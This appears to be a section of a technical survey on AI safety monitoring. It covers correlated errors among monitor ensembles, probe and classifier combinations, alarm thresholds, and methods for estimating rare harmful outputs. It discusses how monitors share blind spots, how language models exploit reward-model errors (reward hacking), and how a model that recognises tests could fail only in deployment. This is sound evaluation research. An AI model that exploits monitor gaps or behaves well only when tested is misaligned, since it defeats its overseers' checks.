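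Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same mathematics problems more often than their pairwise correlations predicted. A statistical model fitted to those correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3% of the 330 problems, but they all failed on 5.2%. Because 5.2% is only 17 problems, the size of the gap is uncertain. A developer should still measure how often all the monitors miss together instead of estimating it from pairs.

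With two monitors, the correlation and the two error rates do determine the result. If the monitors miss a share p₁ and p₂ of harmful texts, they both miss

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two monitors each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on the same case 8.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces this to 7.2%, while keeping it at 0.3 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.1%.

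Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to study pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. They tested 15 models on five datasets, reading each model's verdict from either its text output or a probe. With the outputs adjusted to accept as many claims as the probes, pairs of text outputs jointly accepted 13.3% of the false claims, and pairs of probes jointly accepted 9.1%. The probes did better because they were more accurate; their errors were no less correlated than the outputs' (0.28 against 0.25).

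Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probes of one kind from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe the share rose slightly. Choosing monitors from different companies is therefore a weak safeguard on its own.

### Combining a probe with a text classifier

Monitors may complement each other better when they read different things. *Constitutional Classifiers++* combined a probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations with a separate language model trained to classify the text. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about dangerous weapons, a weighted average of the two scores missed clearly fewer attacks than either score alone. Averaging two text classifiers helped much less, and their scores were more strongly correlated than those of the probe and the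 classifier. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which favours the combination, but equal weights did almost as well.

This doesn't contradict Gorbett and colleagues' finding that errors are as correlated between probes as they are between text outputs. They compared probes with probes and outputs with outputs, so they did not measure how a probe's errors relate to those of a text classifier.

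Running a text classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so the final system uses it only when the probe's score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of real traffic. It then averages the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic, and attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the second monitor the texts whose probe scores were closest to the median. Averaging the two scores gave them more consistent results than replacing the probe's score with the second monitor's or taking the higher of the two. In either design, the second monitor never runs on a harmful text that the probe confidently scores as harmless, so it can't correct that error.

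### Ensembles that differ only by random seed

The easiest way to get several monitors is to train one design several times from different random starting points, or seeds. Bajwa and Poesio followed McKenzie and colleagues in training each attention probe with three seeds and averaging the scores. This reduces the effect of random variation in training, but all three probes learn from the same examples and so have the same gaps. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging three of them lowers the variance by less than 7%.

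Research on reward models gives a fuller test. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers train the language model to earn high scores. With enough training, the language model produces responses that the reward model scores too highly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023) tried to prevent this by training five reward models that differed only by seed and combining their scores. They used the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for variance. Taking the minimum works like the any-monitor rule with the scale reversed, since one low score is enough to reject a response.

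A larger reward model stood in for human judgement. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the training data, then picked the best-scoring of up to 12,500 responses. When they used the mean score, true quality eventually fell as the number of responses grew. Using the minimum or the variance penalty avoided this. If one reward model badly overrates a response, the mean still rises, but the minimum ignores the high score and the variance penalty counts the disagreement against the response.

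None of these rules helps when all the members overrate the same response. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models pretrained with different seeds worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in the final training stage. But all the members still made some of the same errors, and language models exploited them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proved that if an ensemble's members share a bias, adding members leads to a language model aligned with the biased average.

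Mixing model families doesn't necessarily solve this either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average score from four evaluators, including models from three other developers. The model's accuracy on school mathematics rose and then fell, while the average score kept rising.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain that a search makes shared errors worse because picking the highest-scoring of K responses favours those the ensemble overrates. If the error of the mean score has variance v and no heavy tails, the expected overrating of the chosen response is at most √(2v ln K), apart from any constant offset. In the example with r = 0.4, this limit is 1.9 for five evaluators and 32 responses, and infinitely many evaluators would lower it only to 1.7. They also compared six ways of combining five judges on mathematics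 problems, and none clearly beat the plain mean at choosing correct answers. But only 3% of the candidate answers were correct, so the test could have missed moderate differences.

### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

A combined score can rank texts well and still make a poor alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) compared a monitor that used only the visible text, one that used only activations, and one that combined the two. Gao set each monitor's threshold on separate data, aiming to flag at most 5% of harmless cases, then counted detections on new cases.

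| What the monitor predicts | AUROC, combined | Detected, text only | Detected, activations only | Detected, combined |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| High-stakes request | 0.957 | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Model will refuse | 0.935 | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Agent will obey instructions planted in a tool's output | 0.799 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% |

In the first test, the combined monitor missed more than a third of the high-stakes requests at the chosen threshold, despite its high AUROC. On the planted instructions, another probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts but detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

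A model computes its activations from the text it has read, so a perfect reader of that text could in principle work out everything they contain. Real text monitors are imperfect, and activations improved detection in the first two tests. The text monitor in the first test used only words and phrases, so a stronger one might have achieved some of that improvement without activations. In the third test, where the text monitor included forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model, activations did not improve detection.

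False alarms also accumulate over a task. If an agent makes ten harmless attempts and the monitor has an independent 5% chance of flagging each, it has a 40% chance of flagging at least one. Developers therefore need to set the threshold for the combined alarm over the whole task, rather than for each score separately. Gao calibrated on whole cases in the third test, but thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19–20%, probably because the new cases differed from the calibration data.

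Calibration also needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to certify with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A fourth test, in which an agent used a website, had only 23, so Gao's procedure set no threshold.

### Votes over altered copies of one input

A developer with only one monitor can still hold a vote. In randomized smoothing, the developer makes many randomly altered copies of an input, runs the same classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. The attraction is a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the input is a set of numbers, such as an image, and the alterations are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, and p is above one half, then the vote gives the same label to every input within a distance of

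R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.84, R is about equal to σ. The developer has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds only at some level of confidence. If 100 out of 100 copies agree, p is at least 0.97 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.9σ.

The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original classifier. For example, a classifier that thresholds the rippled function from the SmoothGrad section, f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(20x), at 0.16 gives x = 0.08 a positive label. With σ = 0.15, about 64% of noisy copies get a negative label, so the vote is negative, and it stays negative for every input within 0.056 of x. The original classifier gives most inputs in that range a positive label.

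This guarantee is useful if the developer deploys the vote, but it ensures only that the label is stable, not that it is correct. It is not evidence that the original classifier is stable. The vote can also miss harmful text that the original monitor detects. Suppose a monitor detects a harmful request only when a particular ten-word instruction is intact, and each copy omits 10% of the words at random. The instruction stays intact in about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of the copies, so the vote labels the text harmless even though the monitor flags the original.

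### What disagreement reveals

The toxin request's five scores of 0.9, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 have the same mean as five scores of 0.22, but their standard deviation is 0.34 instead of 0. A developer who records the standard deviation as well as the mean can send the toxin request to a human reviewer without lowering the threshold for every text.

Disagreement among judges is a useful warning. Kohli's panel of nine was right on 90.9% of the questions on which all the judges agreed and on only 63.1% of the rest. But its unanimous answers were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

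Unanimity is weak evidence that monitors are right, because disagreement reflects only the errors they don't share. Afrin and Shihab split each monitor's error into a part c common to all of them and an independent part u. The mean of k monitors then has error variance Var(c) + Var(u)/k, while the expected variance among their scores is Var(u) × (k − 1)/k, which doesn't depend on c. If every monitor scores a text 0.3 too low, the scores are identical to those for a text that really is less harmful, so no statistic computed from the scores alone can distinguish the two cases.

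Asking more questions can expose some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues gave their models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, and the researchers can count such cases without knowing which claim is true. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of text outputs shared, depending on the dataset. It can't reveal cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

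Finding the remaining shared errors requires an outside reference, such as a random sample of unflagged texts that people label by hand. The labels have to be accurate, because when one is wrong, all the monitors that scored that text correctly appear to have made the same mistake.

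## Estimating failures too rare to show in an average

Before relying on monitors, a developer will want to know how often the model itself fails. Developers usually estimate this by averaging the failure rate over a set of test queries. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 queries each have a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the last has a 1 in 100 chance. The mean failure rate is about 1 in 100,000, but someone who sends the last query 1,000 times will get about ten harmful answers.

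If every query instead had a 1 in 100,000 chance, the mean would be the same, but sending any one query 1,000 times would have only about a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer. Sending each query once would not distinguish the two cases, because either model has about a 99% chance of passing the whole test.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the query produces a given behaviour. By the square-root rule, estimating this probability p from n sampled answers gives a typical relative error of 1/√(np). When p is 1 in 100,000, getting the error down to 10% takes ten million answers.

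### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. They first had each model answer each question once, choosing the top-ranked token at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers to each question. Another language model judged which answers were harmful.

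| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one answer each | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|--|--|--|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but not in the second.

The judge can also make mistakes, as Angell and colleagues acknowledge, and even rare mistakes matter when it grades 10,000 answers per question. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions even if the model never failed. The low figure for Olmo-3 suggests that this judge errs less often than that, wrongly flagging at most about one answer in 50,000 if its error rate is similar for all five models. But sampling more answers can't reliably confirm a failure rate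 far below the judge's error rate.

### Sampling from a less safe version

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed by drawing them from a different model, called the proposal, that fails more often. It then corrects for the difference:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ).

Here k is the number of sampled answers, p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities of answer xᵢ under the original model and the proposal, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise.

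Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000, and the proposal gives it half the time. Each harmful sample then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A sample of 500 answers contains about 250 harmful ones, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, with a typical error of about 4%. Direct sampling would need about five million answers to be as accurate. The gains are much smaller in practice, because harmful answers vary in wording and their weights can differ enormously.

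Angell and colleagues made their proposal models by steering the original model with a difference in means. To keep a proposal close to the original, they could mix the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original partway through an answer. They chose the settings using 10% of the questions. Their estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling and matched its results. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, and it helped more with sycophancy, which was rarer.

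The estimates could be checked only against 10,000 direct samples per question, and the comparison left out questions for which direct sampling found no failures. It therefore supports estimates down to about 1 in 10,000 but provides little evidence for much smaller ones.

The proposal also has to produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original model. Suppose the original gives harmful answer A with probability 1 in a million and harmful answer B with probability 10 in a million, while the proposal gives A half the time but B only once in a million. If each run samples 500 answers, about 1,999 of every 2,000 runs contain no B, and their estimate is about 1 in a million instead of the correct 11 in a million. The remaining run gives an estimate of about 2%, which is about 1,800 times too high. Importance sampling is unbiased because these estimates average out to the correct value,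 but no single run comes close to it.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid this problem by sampling only from the original model. They generate many answers in parallel and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by the model's activations or, later on, by a harm score. They then copy answers in small groups and drop some from large ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, ten answers out of 1,000 that look likely to turn harmful, each with weight 0.001, might become 250 answers with weight 0.00004 each. Both sets have a total weight of 0.01, but the second has far more chances to reach a harmful ending.

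On three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, the method's average estimates were off by 14–26%, compared with 31–129% for Angell and colleagues' importance sampler with the same number of samples. The reference value for the rarest kind itself has a typical error of about 20%, because it came from only about 25 harmful answers in 10,000.

Averaging over runs of the new method can hide how much the individual runs vary. In a test with a small story-writing model, the average of 40 runs was within about 4% of the reference probability of 1.24 in 100,000. But the reported spread between runs was 2.0 in 100,000, larger than the probability itself, so a developer who runs the method once could get an estimate that is far off.

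Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer widens the definition of harm after collecting the samples. When they reused the samples under the widest definition, the importance sampler's estimate was 58% too low, because its proposal distribution rarely produced the answers newly counted as harmful. The three versions of the new method that used activations were off by at most about 2%.

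### The spread across paraphrases

A precise estimate for one query may not hold for a paraphrase of it. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful questions, without trying to make them more likely to elicit harmful answers. They then used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each paraphrase.

The probability often changed by several powers of ten. For one question to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the riskiest paraphrase. For another question, Phi-4's probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

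Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the risk, so the researchers checked the result by direct sampling. For 100 of the questions, they sampled 100 answers to the original and to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The share of questions with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The increase is therefore real, although some of it may come from changes in meaning, since at least one published paraphrase leaves out the user's stated intention to trick someone.

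Averaging over paraphrases would remove this spread. Suppose 24 paraphrases each have a 1 in 10 million chance of producing a harmful answer and the 25th has a 28% chance. The mean is 1.1%, far from the value for any of them. Averaging the logarithms, a common choice for numbers that differ by many powers of ten, gives about 1 in 5.5 million and hides the dangerous paraphrase almost completely. A developer should report the maximum alongside either average.

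### The worst of n queries

A deployed model will receive many queries that the developer never tested. Let F(τ) be the share of all queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ. If n deployment queries are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that the worst of them exceeds τ is

P(worst of n > τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

In the opening example, one query in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 0.001, so F(0.001) = 0.999. A deployment with 1,000 queries therefore has about a 63% chance of receiving at least one such query.

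Angell and colleagues tested this formula on the 7,725 paraphrases by estimating F from a random 30% of them. The predictions closely matched the risk in the other 70%. Because the split was random, paraphrases of the same question probably ended up in both parts, which makes this an easier test than predicting the risk of new questions. If no test query exceeds τ, the estimate of F(τ) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero, however large n is.

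Jones and colleagues deal with that case by extrapolating. They first convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. They then assume that among the highest scores, the share S(ψ) of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they find the score at which S(ψ) = 1/n and convert it back to a probability.

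The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum approaches one of three standard forms, and the researchers assume the Gumbel form. Under this assumption, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻³. The exponent halves from −6 to −3, so the forecast for the highest probability is 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 3%, among 10,000 queries and 10⁻⁰·⁷⁵, or about 18%, among 100,000.

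### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and the corresponding base models. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence.

The forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 50. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of more than 3,000. A developer therefore can't count on any one forecast being as accurate as the typical one.

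The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Even the exact cutoff for the top 1/n of queries would be too low about 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it. The method therefore tends to overestimate the worst query, which is the safer error for a developer.

The researchers compared this with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores using their mean and standard deviation. Its forecasts were off by an average of 2.4 powers of ten and were too low 72% of the time. The gap between the methods was much larger for forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given threshold, where the average error was about 0.8 powers of ten for the tail method and 3.7 for the log-normal method. Typical queries largely determine the bell curve, and they were a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

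In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and forecast the failure probability of the worst query among up to 10,000. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability in the test as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about 3.

The researchers also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. On individual questions, the tail method's average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. When they first combined ten questions into one score, the tail method lost this advantage, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.06 for the log-normal method. This is probably because combining the questions removed some of the extreme values that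 the tail method relies on.

### Extrapolating from a less safety-trained model

A third approach, logit path extrapolation (May 2026), starts from a version of the model with weaker safety training, which fails often enough to measure cheaply. It mixes the two models' logits at every token:

logits(α) = α × original + (1 − α) × less safe.

The original model corresponds to α = 1. In the developers' experiments, once the failure rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α rose. The method is to measure the rate at several values of α where failures are still common, fit a line to its logarithm, and extend the line to α = 1.

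For example, if the mixed model fails 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, the line reaches 1 in 100,000 at α = 1. This estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the researcher samples 100 answers at α = 0.7 and happens to see two failures instead of one, the estimate rises to about 1 in 6,000. Fitting the line to more values of α reduces this problem.

The developers tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with 200 harmful prompts. They kept the prompts on which the model never complied in 100 attempts and tried to predict which would produce at least one harmful answer in 100,000. The method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than direct sampling to separate the two groups equally well. This comparison tested how well the method ranks prompts by risk, so it doesn't show that the estimated probabilities were equally accurate.

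The method also did better than importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampler drew answers straight from the less safe model, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues used to reduce the sampler's error.

Logit path extrapolation assumes that the line stays straight up to α = 1, and the evidence for this comes from one small model. Like importance sampling, it can also miss failures that the less safe model rarely produces. In the example with answers A and B, adding more of the less safe model would make A more common but could leave B's frequency almost unchanged, so the line would mainly reflect A.

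### Estimates from activations and weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies rare failures that come from rare inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how likely a model is to output a particular token on random inputs of a given kind, such as strings of English words. The model always chose its top-ranked token. The tests used language models with one, two and four layers, and tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method could use about as much compute as 65,000 runs of the model, so direct sampling would usually miss the token.

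Two of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. Two others fit a distribution to the model's activations or logits and extrapolate into its tail, so they don't need to find an input that produces the token. The better of these two, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine any first part with any second part, turning 65,000 real activations into about 4 billion synthetic ones.

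This works only if the parts are close to independent. Suppose a token appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each part is unusually large on 1 in 1,000 inputs. The method would estimate the token's probability as 1 in a million, even if the two parts are never large on the same input.

Importance sampling gave the best results, and both kinds of method beat direct sampling. But searching for a failing input can be hopeless. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a random-looking string of 256 bits. Finding a text that produces a chosen string is practically impossible, yet treating the output as random gives a good estimate of the probability of getting that string, 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

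The ranking of the methods also depends on how researchers score them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates using known true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Without this adjustment, the input searches often estimated the rarest tokens' probabilities as zero, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate them.

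Parulekar and Liu proposed another method, which moves through activation space towards the rare output in stages. If each of six stages keeps a tenth of the activations, the final probability is 1 in a million. Under a score that treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method was best on two of the three models and tied for best on the third. Under a score that heavily penalized underestimates, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it mostly erred by overestimating. A developer screening for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer quadratic logit decomposition for that reason.

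ARC has since tried to estimate a network's behaviour directly from its weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) worked with simple networks with random weights. Starting from the distribution of the inputs, they calculated how each layer changes the means of the activations, the correlations between them and some more complex statistics, without running any inputs through the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

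The advantage was larger for rare events. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much computation as N samples. N samples would have only about a 1% chance of containing such an event. But the method relies on the weights being random. In a trained network, the statistics it leaves out can matter much more, and ARC has not yet found a way to decide which ones to track.

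### Triggers outside the test and models that recognise it

The deployment forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Suppose that 1 query in 100,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing the phrase, in which case the line fitted to its ten highest scores describes only the other queries. A deployment with a million queries would then produce about ten failures that couldn't be predicted from that line, because they come from a separate group of queries.

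Jones and colleagues did not test changes in the kind of query, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, far fewer than the billions a widely used model receives. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions, on models that don't reason at length, so their results don't cover failures that develop over a conversation or a long task.

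A model that recognises a test is a harder problem, because the signs of the test are part of the query. If a model behaves well whenever a query looks artificial, importance sampling can correctly estimate that it almost never fails on that query. But the estimate would not show how often the model fails on a real user's query without those signs.

ARC proposes estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour over a distribution of inputs broad enough to include any input the model might receive in deployment, even if each one is extremely unlikely to be sampled. That would require an estimator that can detect a failure without finding an input that causes it. In trained language models, ARC has tested such estimators only on the probability of a single output token, and only in models with at most four layers.
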